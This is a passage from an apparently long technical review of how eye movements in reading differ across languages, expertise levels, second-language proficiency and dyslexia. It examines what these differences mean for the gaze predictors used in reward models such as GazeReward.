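| Readers | 101 | 99 | 103 |
| Words per sentence | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.6 |
| Fixations per sentence | 13.0 | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| Average length of a fixation | 226 ms | 203 ms | 199 ms |
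| Words skipped | 57% | 35% | 23% |
| Total fixation time per sentence | 2,989 ms | 3,398 ms | 3,222 ms |

Chinese readers had been the slowest in 2016, but in the combined data they were the fastest, and their lead over English readers was statistically clear. The evidence was too weak to show whether English and Finnish readers differed. So the prediction of equal times failed for one of the three languages.

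The reversal came mostly from the new Chinese students, who spent 838 milliseconds less on each sentence than earlier students at the same university in Tianjin. That difference is about twice the gap between Chinese and English readers in the combined data. The team attributes the faster reading to cultural changes in the decade between the two groups, and suggests that education policy may have encouraged students to read quickly.

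Fixation patterns were more stable. In both studies, Chinese readers made fewer and longer fixations than the others, as expected if each fixation on a dense script takes in more information and needs more time. Finnish readers skipped the fewest words and were the most likely to look at a word again straight away.

The same main factors also influenced reading time in all three languages. The 2024 team counted the strokes needed to write each word, because letters and Chinese characters are not comparable units. The letter "l" has one stroke, "t" has two and "k" has three. Sentences took about 211 milliseconds longer to read for each additional word and 96 milliseconds longer for each additional stroke in the average word. Sentences with more common words took less time.

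A word's frequency only roughly indicates how much a reader expects it, because context also matters. People read a word faster when the preceding text makes it predictable. Most tests of this effect have used native readers of English, but researchers have replicated it in other languages and writing systems. Liversedge and colleagues (2016) list word length, frequency and predictability as the three influences on reading time found across languages.

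These shared influences are the best argument for using English readers as a stand-in for others. A predictor trained on English readers learns that long, rare and unexpected words take more time to read, which is also true for readers of other languages. But it could still get the size of these effects wrong. Liversedge and colleagues found in 2024 that word frequency affected Finnish readers more than English readers on the first pass through a sentence.

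### Which way and how far readers look ahead

Researchers measure the perceptual span by hiding part of the text while people read. A computer shows normal text in a small window around the point where the eyes are resting, obscures everything else, and moves the window whenever the eyes move. If people still read normally, they were getting little from the hidden text. In English, the span reaches much further right than left.

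In 1981, Alexander Pollatsek and three colleagues ran the first test of whether the lopsided span depends on reading direction, according to *Reading Direction and the Central Perceptual Span in Urdu and English* (Paterson, McGowan and colleagues, 2014). They recruited Israelis who read both Hebrew and English. The window showed either 14 characters to the left and 4 to the right, or the reverse. Participants read Hebrew better with the longer side on the left, and English better with it on the right.

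Paterson and colleagues found the same reversal in twelve people who read both Urdu and English, and report that their laboratory had also found it in Arabic. They blurred the text outside the window instead of replacing its letters with x's, because Urdu letters join up and change shape, and replacing them would have disrupted the script far more than it disrupts English. The table shows the average fixation duration when the window extended 2.5 degrees of visual angle (about nine letters) to one side and half a degree to the other.

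| Text shown | Urdu | English |
|---|---|---|
| All text normal | 272 ms | 233 ms |
| Window extends further left | 274 ms | 276 ms |
| Window extends further right | 290 ms | 245 ms |

Urdu readers lost almost nothing when they could see further left, and English readers lost relatively little when they could see further right. The span changed direction when the same people switched languages, so its direction cannot be a fixed trait of the reader. The left half of the brain usually dominates language and receives information from the right side of the visual field first, but if this wiring determined the span, the span should have extended to the right in both languages.

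Where the eyes land in a word also depends on reading direction. Deutsch and Rayner (1999), in *Initial fixation location effects in reading Hebrew words*, found that Hebrew readers' eyes tend to land to the right of a word's centre, whereas in English they land to the left. In both languages, this is the half of the word that comes first.

A mirror-image difference like this would hardly affect a gaze predictor, because computers store Hebrew and Urdu text in reading order. Text further left on the page comes later in the token sequence, just as text further right does in English. The perceptual span that Lee and colleagues built into their reward model works on this sequence, so it would not need reversing.

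Findings about how far ahead readers see are harder to apply from one script to another. The experiments on Hebrew and Urdu tested direction and did not measure the full span, but saccade length gives an indirect indication of it. In the 2024 data from Liversedge and colleagues, forward saccades averaged 9.5 characters in English and 4.3 in Chinese. The difference is smaller in visual angle, at 4.3 and 3.1 degrees. Siegelman and colleagues cite research that places Hebrew between the two, and they link this order to how much information each script fits into a given space. A span measured in English letters or tokens would therefore probably be the wrong size for Chinese.

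### Whether English is a misleading model

Much of the evidence about eye movements in reading comes from English. Siegelman and colleagues examined 1,078 papers on the subject published from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57.5% of them studied English. Chinese came next, with 11%. Only 40 papers compared languages directly, and none compared more than three. The papers covered 28 languages in total, whereas *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)* puts the number of written languages at roughly 4,000.

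The psychologist David Share criticised this imbalance in 2008, in a paper whose title called English an "outlier" orthography. English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation. "Mint" and "pint" differ by one letter and do not rhyme, while Finnish readers can work out how to say a word from its spelling. Children also seem to learn to read aloud faster in languages with regular spelling, though it is less clear that they understand more. Researchers who mostly study English may therefore mistake the effects of its irregular spelling for facts about reading in general. In 2014, Share broadened the criticism to cover the field's reliance on alphabets, which studying more Spanish or German would not fix.

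The first wave of MECO provides some evidence that adults reading English silently do not move their eyes in an unusual way, although English may well be an outlier in its spelling. Siegelman and colleagues grouped the 13 languages by readers' eye movements, and the main division separated Finnish, Estonian and Turkish, which have the longest words, from the rest. English was grouped with Spanish, Dutch, Korean and Russian, even though Spanish has regular spelling and Korean and Russian have their own scripts. Eye movements are the relevant comparison for gaze predictors, because these models learn from adults reading silently.

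The reply covers only the languages in that analysis, all of which put spaces between words. The second wave suggests that reading varies more widely. Readers of Hindi and Basque tended to make more and longer fixations per word, while readers of Chinese skipped more words than the other groups and went back to earlier words more often. English looks ordinary among the first-wave languages, but those languages are a narrow basis for calling it typical of reading in general.

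### Speed, attention and the word as a unit

Some of these differences would affect a gaze predictor much more than others, and overall speed probably matters least. If one group takes a fifth longer over every word, the words still rank in the same order by reading time, and developers can remove the difference by rescaling the data. Without rescaling, the difference could affect a method such as GazeDistrib, whose formula is sensitive to speed.

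Rescaling cannot remove differences in which words get attention. English uses three words for "in the house", two of them short and easy to skip. Finnish uses one, *talossa*, whose ending means "in", and nothing in it corresponds to "the". Because Finnish expresses much of its grammar within nouns and verbs, it has fewer small words to skip. In the 2024 data, Finnish readers looked at 77% of words, compared with 65% for English readers. GazeDistrib would therefore probably spread a reward more evenly across words in Finnish than in English, where words such as "the" get very little.

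Comparisons also become doubtful when it is unclear what counts as a word, which happens even in languages with spaces. English writes "health insurance" as two words, but German writes *Krankenversicherung* as one. Reading speed in words per minute is misleading for the same reason. In the 2024 study, the English readers read about 258 words per minute of fixation time and the Finnish readers 198. Yet the Finnish readers spent slightly less time on each sentence, which said the same thing in fewer words.

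In Chinese the problem is more basic, because no spaces mark where words begin and end. In their 2016 study, Liversedge and colleagues counted any group of characters with its own dictionary entry as a word, while the MECO team relied on the judgement of linguists. The choice affects every reading measure. If a reader looks at only one character of a pair, the result is one fixated word if the pair is treated as a single word, but one fixated word and one skipped word if each character is treated as its own. Even apparent similarities between languages can depend on the unit. In 1985, Sun, Morita and Stark reported reading rates of 390 units per minute for Chinese and 380 words per minute for English, but only after applying a conversion factor of 1.5, which Liversedge and colleagues consider arbitrary.

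Reading times for individual words are also less stable in Chinese. The second wave of MECO included 39 readers of Basque and 39 of simplified Chinese. The reliability of each word's average total reading time, calculated in much the same way as for GECO, was 0.89 for Basque and 0.61 for Chinese. One likely reason is that Chinese readers skip many words, so fewer people contribute to each average. Most Chinese words are also one or two characters long, so there may be less real variation between them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, researchers would need about 200 readers of Chinese to get averages as reliable as those from 39 readers of Basque.

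## How reading differs with expertise, proficiency and dyslexia

Differences between languages affect a gaze predictor only if developers use it beyond English, but differences between readers of the same language already matter because it predicts the same eye movements for every reader of a text. Differences between two groups matter more when the gap between them is large relative to the variation within each group. They also matter more when the slower group takes longer over particular words rather than over everything, because rescaling removes only a uniform difference.

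### Students reading inside and outside their subject

Expertise is hard to study because experts often differ from other people in more than what they know. For example, researchers who compared people with more and less knowledge of the Harry Potter books had trouble separating that knowledge from how much the participants read in general. In the Potsdam Textbook Corpus (PoTeC), the same people read texts from their own subject and from another one, which reduces this problem.

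Jakobi, Kern and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 75 native speakers of German at the University of Potsdam for the *PoTeC* corpus. Of these, 43 studied biology and 32 physics; 28 were in their first semester and 47 were master's or doctoral students. Everyone read six passages from biology textbooks and six from physics textbooks, each about 158 words long. After each passage they answered three questions about its content and three general questions about its topic, which the passage did not answer.

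The average scores come from Škrjanec, Broy and Demberg (2023), in *Expert-adapted language models improve the fit to reading times*.

| Questions | Biology students | Physics students |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of the biology topics | 76% | 61% |
| Content of the biology passages | 53% | 39% |
| General knowledge of the physics topics | 51% | 63% |
| Content of the physics passages | 25% | 33% |

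Every question had four options, so the biology students did no better than chance on the content of the physics passages. The gap between the groups in each row is 0.6 to 0.8 of a standard deviation, so many "novices" knew more than some of the "experts".

The students also read faster in their own subject. Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, counted every student as an expert in their own subject and a novice in the other. Experts' total reading time was 81 milliseconds (about 15%) shorter per word. The time before their eyes first left the word was only 11 milliseconds (about 4%) shorter, so most of the difference arose when novices went back to words they had already looked at.

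The saving was not uniform. Škrjanec and Demberg also compared common words with technical terms, which made up about a fifth of the passages and ranged from "proteins" to vocabulary that only specialists would know. Their published coefficients imply roughly these total reading times for words of the same length, frequency and position in the text:

| | Common word | Technical term | Extra time on the technical term |
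|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in own subject | 450 ms | 490 ms | 8% |
| Reading in the other subject | 500 ms | 610 ms | 22% |

No single scaling factor can convert the experts' reading times into the novices'. Multiplying the experts' times by 1.1 would match the novices on common words but leave the times on technical terms about 11% too short. The earlier analysis by Škrjanec and colleagues supports this. They analysed the two kinds of word separately and found that the effect of expertise was about six times as large on technical terms as on common words.

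This is the clearest evidence in this area that a reader trait changes the pattern of reading as well as its speed. It also concerns words that chatbots use often. If a pharmacist and a patient both ask how two medicines interact and get the same answer, they will probably linger on different parts of it.

But the effect of expertise is modest compared with the ordinary variation between people. The standard errors that Škrjanec and Demberg report imply that students' average reading times varied with a standard deviation of very roughly 30%, about twice the effect of expertise. Comparing each student with themselves let them measure the effect precisely, but it would be hard to spot by watching a single student. EyeBench's *PoTeC DE* is a public test of how well algorithms can recognise expertise in these recordings. An algorithm that used only reading speed was right about 59% of the time,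 giving experts and novices equal weight, compared with 51% for guessing.

The result also depends on how "expert" is defined. Jakobi and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting only master's and doctoral students reading in their own subject. These readers were faster and went back less often, but the physicists among them reread more and took longer over physics than the biologists did over biology. *Exploring the Effect of Nominal Compound Structure in Scientific Texts* (Landwehr, Krielke and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2025), a study of compound nouns in the same recordings, suggests that experts may have an advantage outside their own subject too. Some of the apparent effect of knowing biology could therefore come from practice with scientific prose in general.

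PoTeC probably understates the gap between a specialist and a layperson. Its novices were science students reading about a neighbouring science, and its experts, under the broader definition, included students a few months into university. Škrjanec and Demberg acknowledge that this leaves out complete novices, but defend the choice because students of unrelated subjects, such as literature and computer science, might differ in how much they read.

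### Reading English as a second language

English has far more second-language speakers than native speakers, so many people who read a chatbot's English answers are probably reading in a second language. Some of the volunteers who ranked answers for OASST1 probably were too. But the gaze predictors were trained mostly or entirely on eye movements from native readers.

In the second-language part of MECO, people from many countries read the same English texts. Kuperman, Schroeder and colleagues describe a second wave of 661 people in *New Data on Text Reading in English as a Second Language*. Nearly all were university students, and they came from 16 samples, including one of 50 native English speakers at the University of Southampton. Everyone read 12 short factual texts, taken from practice material for North American college placement tests, and answered two multiple-choice questions about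 each.

The native speakers read faster than most second-language samples. They made fewer and shorter fixations, skipped more words and were less likely to look at a word again. Their comprehension accuracy, however, was comparable to that of most second-language groups. Average comprehension scores fell between 70% and 75% in 11 of the 16 samples.

The groups overlap here too. Some second-language samples, including both groups of German speakers, matched or exceeded the native speakers on certain eye-movement measures. But the Southampton sample stood apart from the rest more consistently than any other.

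"Second-language reader" is also a broad label. Most of the Hindi speakers in the study had been taught in English since primary school, and for some participants elsewhere English was a third or later language. How well people know English may therefore be more informative than whether it is their first language. Kuperman and colleagues tested participants' command of English, for example by asking them to choose the right definitions of English words. The table gives the correlations between vocabulary scores and eye movements across all 661 readers.

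| Reading measure | Correlation with vocabulary score |
|---|---|
| Words read per minute | 0.43 |
| Skipping rate | 0.32 |
| Total reading time per word | −0.49 |
| First fixation duration | −0.35 |
| Chance of fixating a word again before leaving it | −0.45 |
| Chance of returning to a word after reading further | −0.09 |

Vocabulary accounts for about 24% of the variation between readers in total reading time, 18% in reading speed and 10% in skipping (the squares of the correlations). These are substantial links for a single short test, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Differences in effort or general ability do not seem to explain much of the rest, because motivation and non-verbal intelligence correlated only weakly with the eye-movement measures, with no correlation stronger than 0.16.

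The last two rows of the table suggest that proficiency changes more than speed. People with smaller vocabularies fixated a word several times before moving on but were hardly more likely to come back to it later, whereas PoTeC's novices lost most of their time by going back. A predictor that outputs several reading measures would therefore need to adjust them by different amounts for each kind of reader, rather than apply a single correction for slowness.

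Long reading times also seem to mean different things in the two studies. PoTeC's novices read slowly and understood less. MECO's second-language readers were mostly slower than the native speakers but understood about as much, and across all 661 people the correlation between reading speed and comprehension was only 0.22. A reward model that learns to treat long predicted reading times as a sign that the reader is struggling could be right about a biology student stuck on a physics passage but wrong about a Chilean student who is reading carefully and following well.

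Second-language readers seem likely to slow down most on rare words, because someone who has read less English has met those words less often. A word like "notwithstanding" may be to them what a technical term is to a novice. If so, lower proficiency would change the pattern of reading times across words in much the same way as expertise does. But the correlations that Kuperman and colleagues report use each reader's average over all words, so they cannot show whether the slowing is greatest on rare ones.

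CELER, the corpus of *Wall Street Journal* sentences, is better suited to measuring the effect of word frequency. Its second-language readers spoke Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish as a first language. They and the native readers each read 156 sentences, half of which were the same for everyone, so readers can be compared on identical words. The other half differed for each reader, which gives the corpus many more words than a fully shared set would.

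MECO probably gives too narrow a picture of second-language reading, since its participants could all cope with college-level texts. Kuperman and colleagues also excluded people with unusually fluent English, such as students of English and anyone who had lived in an English-speaking country for more than six months. Chatbot users include both weaker and more fluent readers. An engineer who has worked in London for ten years may read much as the Southampton students do, while a recent migrant trying to understand a tenancy agreement may be slower than anyone in the corpus.

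### Dyslexia and limited schooling

Dyslexia makes it hard to recognise written words quickly and accurately. The Danish eye-tracking corpus CopCo began with 22 native speakers who had no known reading impairment (Hollenstein, Barrett and Björnsdóttir, 2022, *The Copenhagen Corpus of Eye Tracking Recordings from Natural Reading*). By 2024 it also included 19 native speakers with dyslexia and 10 people reading Danish as a second language. All of them read from the same collection of speeches.

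Reading speed varied widely among the original 22 participants, even without dyslexia as a factor. Their average time per screen of text ranged from 10 to 26 seconds. Some of that range may come from the texts, because people read different speeches. Age does not obviously explain it, since the oldest participant, at 62, was faster than average. Readers with dyslexia would have to take 50% longer than these participants, on average, to match the slowest of them.

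It is harder to say whether people with dyslexia differ by that much, and on which words. Jakobi and colleagues' survey of datasets lists several studies in which algorithms learned to recognise dyslexia from eye movements, which gives reason to think the difference is systematic. These studies do not establish its size, because an algorithm can combine many small signals. They also do not show whether a gaze predictor would need to change its output for a few words or for all of them.

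MECO offers an indirect clue about dyslexia. Participants had 45 seconds to read aloud as many made-up words as they could, which tests the ability to sound out unfamiliar words, something people with dyslexia often find difficult. Participants with lower scores tended to read for longer in total (a correlation with score of −0.40), refixate words more before leaving them (−0.44) and skip fewer words (0.37), but they returned to earlier words hardly any more often (−0.11). If dyslexia has similar effects, it would change which words readers fixate as well as how long they take. The comparison is loose because most of these participants were reading a second language, and a low score may only mean that someone was unsure how English is pronounced.

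Even indirect evidence about adults with little schooling is scarce. In MECO's second wave, mean education ranged from 12 to 18 years across samples. CopCo's original readers had all completed at least secondary school, and everyone in PoTeC was at university. These are among the more varied collections, but none includes a group of adults who left school early.

Dyslexic readers cannot represent this group. Someone with dyslexia may have a degree and a large vocabulary, whereas someone who left school at twelve may recognise familiar words easily but have had little practice with long sentences or official language. It would also be unsafe to extend MECO's correlations to weaker readers, because they describe differences among people who read well enough to study at university. The relationship could be much steeper, or take a different form, among people who do not.

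The evidence that other people read differently is therefore weakest for the readers people might worry about most. It would be surprising if adults with limited literacy read the way the GECO students did, but a developer who wanted to correct a predictor for them would not know which words' predictions to change or by how much.

### Reading skill, memory and the fit of language models

Much of the variation within groups is stable. Kuperman and colleagues compared each person's average on odd-numbered words with their average on even-numbered words, and the reliability of every eye-movement measure was above 0.90. Someone who skips many words in one half also skips many in the other. This strengthens an objection to comparing readers by group, because a single prediction may also miss the lasting habits of many native-speaking students, even though their group is represented in the data.

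The objection is fair about reading speed. It is less convincing when a group shares knowledge that the predictor lacks, because the predictor then makes errors on the same words for most of the group. Experiments with language models help separate these two cases.

Researchers calculate a word's surprisal, or how unexpected it is, from the probability that a language model assigns to it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words).

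A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. But a word that surprises one person may not surprise another. A biologist may well expect "fork" after "replication", because a replication fork is the place where DNA splits during copying, but most other people would not.

Škrjanec and Demberg tested whether a language model trained further on the reader's own field predicts reading times better. They trained one copy of a small German model on biology articles and another on physics articles, mostly from Wikipedia. They compared three ways of calculating surprisal for the PoTeC passages. The first used the original model for everyone. The second matched the model to the text, using the biology model for biology passages regardless of who was reading. The third matched the model to the reader, using the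 biology model for biology students even when they were reading physics.

The table shows how much each version improved a statistical model of reading times that already included word length, word frequency and the reader's expertise. The units are points of log-likelihood, and higher is better.

| Source of surprisal | Time before first leaving the word | Go-past time | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
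| General model | 77 | 111 | 141 |
| Model matched to the text | 84 | 115 | 145 |
| Model matched to the reader | 86 | 155 | 176 |

Matching the model to the reader was clearly better than matching it to the text for go-past time and total reading time, but no better for the time before the eyes first leave a word. The choice of reader therefore matters for total reading time, the only measure that GazeReward's smaller predictor produces.

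For total reading time, the general model still provided about four fifths of the improvement that the matched model did. In the earlier study, Škrjanec and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the surprisal values of general and specialist models. Most of what makes a word unexpected to a biologist makes it unexpected to a physicist too. A generic predictor misses a real but fairly small amount, at least for two groups of science students, and much of what it misses involves specialist vocabulary.

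How well language models predict reading times may also depend on readers' general cognitive ability. In *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, Haller, Bolliger and Jäger (2024) combined reading times with people's scores on cognitive tests, and examined both surprisal and entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next word. According to Škrjanec and Demberg, Haller and colleagues found that surprisal predicted reading times more accurately for people with lower scores, and that people with higher scores might be less sensitive to how predictable a word is.

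This finding suggests that a model does not always fit the most skilled readers best. Perhaps strong readers recognise words so easily that an unexpected one takes them little extra time to read. The finding does not apply directly to gaze predictors, which learn from recordings of eye movements rather than from text alone. Also, a low score on a cognitive test does not mean that a volunteer in a reading study has low literacy.

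Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, probably also contributes. A reader who forgets the start of a long sentence may have to go back to it, which would add time to particular words rather than to all of them. Škrjanec and Demberg cite early evidence that language models with an artificially limited memory predict human reading times better than models that retain far more of the preceding text than a person could. So far, this work has fitted models to the average reader. As a next step, they propose giving models different memory limits and testing whether each model best predicts the reading of people with similar memory limits. This requires recordings from readers who have also taken memory tests.

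## How many readers become one predicted reader

Researchers build a gaze predictor by averaging and rescaling eye-movement recordings and fitting a model to the result. The argument's third premise is that differences between readers remain after these steps. The steps remove almost all of the difference if a group is slower over every word, but some can remain if the group lingers over different words than other readers do, and only if it supplies enough of the recordings.

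### Averaging and dividing

Huang and Hollenstein (2023) describe the smaller of GazeReward's two predictors in *Long-Range Language Modeling with Selective Cache*. They originally built it to choose which earlier words a language model should keep in a limited memory. They took each word's total reading time in four corpora, evened out the differences between corpora, averaged over everyone who had read the word, and sorted the results into twelve levels.

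They count 1.6 million words of reading, counting a word once for each person who read it. Based on the corpora's published sizes, the total is about that for native readers alone and over 2 million with GECO's bilinguals included. The predictor therefore very probably learned only from the 54 native readers.

Huang and colleagues divided each reading time by the mean for its corpus to even out differences between the corpora, and the predictor's makers seem to have done the same. Hollenstein and Zhang's *Entity Recognition at First Sight* (2019) reports that the average time on a word before the eyes first leave it is 232 milliseconds in GECO, 237 in Dundee and 265 in ZuCo. Without the division, a word might look harder simply because it came from ZuCo. But if ZuCo's readers were slower than the others, the division removes that difference too.

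An invented example shows what these two steps do. Several groups of people read the words "cell", "undergoes" and "cytokinesis" (the biological term for a cell splitting in two).

| Readers | "cell" | "undergoes" | "cytokinesis" | After division by the row's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster group | 200 ms | 400 ms | 600 ms | 0.50, 1.00, 1.50 |
| Slower group | 300 ms | 600 ms | 900 ms | 0.50, 1.00, 1.50 |
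| Novice | 200 ms | 300 ms | 700 ms | 0.50, 0.75, 1.75 |
| Expert | 250 ms | 300 ms | 350 ms | 0.83, 1.00, 1.17 |
| Nine novices and one expert, averaged | 205 ms | 300 ms | 665 ms | 0.53, 0.77, 1.71 |

The slower group spends 50% longer on every word, so after division its times are identical to the faster group's. The novice and the expert still differ after division because they spend their time on different words. But when one expert is averaged with nine novices, the result is almost the same as the novices' own average. This loss of the expert's pattern comes from averaging rather than division, and changing the scale cannot reverse it.

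The first result holds only if the two groups form separate corpora. Within a corpus, everyone's times are divided by the same number, so slow readers keep their larger values and count for more in the average. A reader who takes twice as long as another has twice the influence on which words appear difficult.

The German textbook corpus PoTeC gives a rough idea of how much of the difference between experts and novices would remain if each group had its own corpus. Its novices spent about 24% longer on technical terms than its experts. When each group's times are divided by that group's mean, technical terms take 1.17 times the average for novices and 1.07 times for experts, a gap of about 9%. More than half of the original gap therefore came from novices reading more slowly overall.

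Averaging also removes a great deal of variation that has nothing to do with groups. *CMCL 2022 Shared Task on Multilingual and Crosslingual Prediction of Human Reading* (Hollenstein, Chersoni and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which teams had to predict both the average for each word and how much readers differed on it. In the main task's data, drawn from eight corpora, the standard deviation of total reading time between readers was typically about half the average. Some of that spread is chance, since nobody reads a word exactly the same way twice. Neither of GazeReward's predictors outputs this spread, so a word that everyone reads in 300 milliseconds can look the same as one that half the readers skip and the rest puzzle over.

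### Sorting words into levels

After averaging, Huang and Hollenstein ranked the words by reading time and cut the ranking into twelve groups of nearly equal size, numbered 0 to 11. The predictor learned these numbers rather than milliseconds. Huang and colleagues explain that a model trained on the raw values would mostly learn the pattern of the largest ones, and that very long times are too rare to provide many examples. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues think this step partly explains why the smaller predictor often did better in GazeReward.

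Sorting keeps only each word's rank. If two groups' reading times put the words in the same order, the words get the same levels for both groups, however far apart the times are. In the example, both the novice and the expert spend the most time on "cytokinesis" and the least on "cell". With three words and three levels, the words get the same levels of 0, 1 and 2 for both readers, so sorting removes the difference that remained after division.

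The difference between the groups comes back if they rank the words differently. If we add a long everyday word that takes everyone 500 milliseconds, the novice spends longer on "cytokinesis" than on this word and the expert spends less. With four levels, the term is then level 3 for the novice and level 2 for the expert. In a real corpus, technical terms could move past thousands of ordinary words in the ranking this way. But a word already in the top twelfth cannot get a higher level, even if one group finds it five times as hard.

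Rank was enough for the predictor's original use, because the language model kept only the words whose predicted level was above a cutoff, about a quarter of them. The difference between a brief hesitation and getting stuck might be more useful to a reward model.

For the larger predictor, described in *TorontoCL at CMCL 2021 Shared Task*, Li and Rudzicz (2021) averaged over readers and kept the relative sizes of the reading times instead of sorting words into levels. To combine two sources of data, they rescaled the Provo corpus so that each measure had the same mean and standard deviation as in ZuCo. This removes more than division does. If the expert's three times were rescaled to the novice's mean and standard deviation, 250, 300 and 350 milliseconds would become 135, 400 and 665. The expert would then appear to struggle with "cytokinesis" nearly as much as the novice, who took 700 milliseconds.

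The rescaling probably does little harm with Provo and ZuCo, whose readers aren't known to differ in this way. But if someone added recordings of experts or second-language readers using the same method, it could remove much of what made those recordings worth adding.

### Fitting a model to the averages

Suppose researchers skipped the averaging and gave the predictor each person's reading times separately. The result would be much the same. For a word that several people read in times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, a predictor that receives only text has to output one value *c* for all of them. Training of the kind that Li and Rudzicz used makes the squared error as small as possible:

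Σᵢ (*t*ᵢ − *c*)².

The value of *c* that does this is the mean of the times, so individual recordings help only if the predictor also receives information about the reader.

Fitting also smooths the averages, because the predictor has to generalise from the words in its corpora to all other words. Much of what it learns depends on simple features of words. Li and Rudzicz first tried a model that used only a word's length, its frequency in English, and whether it contained capitals or punctuation. For total reading time, this model improved on a constant guess by about 86% as much as their RoBERTa model did. Length and frequency affect nearly all readers in the same direction, so a predictor trained on another group would probably give similar predictions to the existing ones for most words. This is the best objection to the third premise. The reply is that groups differ in the size of these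 effects, and that the remaining disagreements would fall on the same sorts of words each time.

The predictors' errors are fairly large compared with such differences. Li and Rudzicz built their model for the contest that Hollenstein, Chersoni and colleagues (2021) ran and describe in *CMCL 2021 Shared Task on Eye-Tracking Prediction*. It came third of thirteen, and its error on total reading time works out at about 37 milliseconds per word, or 29% of the average of 129. That is about three times the 9% gap estimated from PoTeC. For the smaller predictor, Huang and Hollenstein report a mean squared error of 4.02, or a typical miss of two levels out of twelve. Always guessing the middle of the scale would give a mean squared error of about 11.9.

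A group difference too small to notice on a single word can still build up over a long answer, because it goes the same way on every technical term, while ordinary errors go in both directions and partly cancel out.

Both error figures come from sentences the predictors had not seen, but the people who read those sentences had also supplied the training data. The figures therefore show that the predictors can handle new text, but not whether they can handle new readers. The organisers of the 2021 contest suggested that the proportion of readers who fixate a word may be especially hard to predict because it depends on who is reading. However, the systems improved most over a constant guess on this measure, so their results only weakly support the idea.

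Tokenization is another source of error, and it affects the words on which groups are likely to differ most. When a tokenizer splits a word, Huang and Hollenstein's method gives each piece the level of the whole word. GazeReward's remapping then divides the sum of these values among the reward model's tokens, so "astrophotography" went from three pieces near the top level of 11 to five tokens of 6.58 each, closer to the value of a middling word. If the reward model's tokenizer had also split it into three, each piece would have kept a value of about 11. Tokenizers mostly split long and rare words, which include many technical terms. In GazeReward, a real difference between experts and novices on such a word could easily be smaller than the error from tokenization.

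### What freezing does and does not fix

Suppose the people who ranked the answers found "cytokinesis" much easier than its predicted reading time implies. The predictor is frozen, so their rankings can adjust only the projector and parts of the reward model.

How much this helps depends on the kind of error. If the raters were simply faster than the recorded readers, the projector could learn to treat every value as smaller, and nothing would be lost. It can also rescale parts of the range, but it cannot separate two tokens with the same predicted values. If "cytokinesis" and a long everyday word are both predicted at level 10, the projector produces the same gaze embedding for both, even if raters find one of them easy.

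The reward model also receives the text, so it could in principle learn that a long predicted look at a biological term matters less than one at an everyday word. But it would have to learn this from about 6,000 preference pairs, most of which have nothing to do with biology. Any correction would also be fitted to the raters as a group, so if a pharmacist and a patient disagreed about an answer, their preferences would push the correction in opposite directions.

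Developers could unfreeze the predictor, but that would create a different problem. Huang and colleagues tried something similar in language models that do more computation on words with longer predicted fixations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Source of the fixation values | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Frozen predictor trained on human reading | 75.7 |
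| Predictor trained only on the language task | 70.5 |
| Word frequency | 74.7 |
| Random numbers | 77.3 |

The predictor that was free to learn from the task did best, but its output no longer predicted how people read. Its values varied less from word to word than human fixations, and it tended to give low values to rare words, which people usually look at for longer. An unfrozen gaze predictor in a reward model might likewise drift towards whatever helped it match the raters' choices, without becoming a better model of how the raters read. Freezing the predictor keeps its predictions tied to how real people read, but only the people whose eye movements it was trained on.

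In the frequency row, a rule that gave rarer words higher values worked slightly better than the predictor trained on human readers. These were small models on a different task, but the result fits Li and Rudzicz's finding that simple facts about words account for much of what a gaze predictor learns.

### Predicted and recorded reading of chatbot answers

OASST-ETC makes it possible to compare a predictor's output with the eye movements of people doing a rater's job. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recruited 26 people and kept the data from 24, whose average age was about 32. All had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught mainly in English. Participants had to be highly proficient in English, but it did not have to be their first language.

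The researchers chose 360 English prompts from OASST1, each with its two most contrasting responses, and divided them into eight sets of 45. Three people worked on each set. Each person had to judge 30 prompts, reading and rating one response, then the other, before choosing the better one. They could turn down up to 15 prompts for lack of background knowledge, which was sensible for collecting good judgements but also let them avoid the answers they would have read as novices. Where several people had read the same text, the team averaged their reading measures to "mitigate individual differences".

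Lopez-Cardona and colleagues then compared preferred and rejected responses, first in the recordings and after that in the output of Li and Rudzicz's predictor. The table shows how much higher each measure was for rejected responses, in standard deviations of the within-pair difference.

| Reading measure | Recorded, all pairs | Predicted, all pairs | Recorded, unanimous pairs | Predicted, unanimous pairs |
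|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| First fixation duration | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.25 | 0.01 (not significant) |

People spent slightly longer on the words of rejected responses. Word length does not explain this, because the preferred responses had longer words, which usually take more time to read. The effect size of 0.20 is small and means that the rejected response had the longer average reading time in roughly 58% of pairs.

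Across all pairs, the predicted difference was about 40% smaller than the recorded one for total reading time and about two-thirds smaller for number of fixations. In the 107 pairs on which all three readers agreed, none of the predicted measures differed significantly. For first fixation duration, though, the predicted effect was almost as large as the recorded one and only just missed significance (p = 0.051). The predicted differences shrank mainly in the measures that include second looks and returns to a word, which is also where PoTeC's novices lost most of their time.

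The labels complicate this comparison because "preferred" and "rejected" refer to the rankings of OASST1's volunteers, even where the people in the laboratory chose the other response. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept these labels because a reward model would be trained on them. The recorded effects therefore show how one group read answers that another group had ranked. The differences might have been larger if the answers had been labelled by the readers' own choices.

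The gap between predicted and recorded reading may also have several causes. The laboratory readers never looked at about 51% of the words, compared with about 33% for ZuCo's readers. People comparing answers may skim more than people reading single sentences, but the two projects also used different texts and equipment. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues mainly blame the predictor's small training set and its lack of data from this task. Their results show that the predicted reader is a poor stand-in for these raters on some measures, but not how much of the mismatch comes from who the original readers were.

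### Unseen languages and unfamiliar readers

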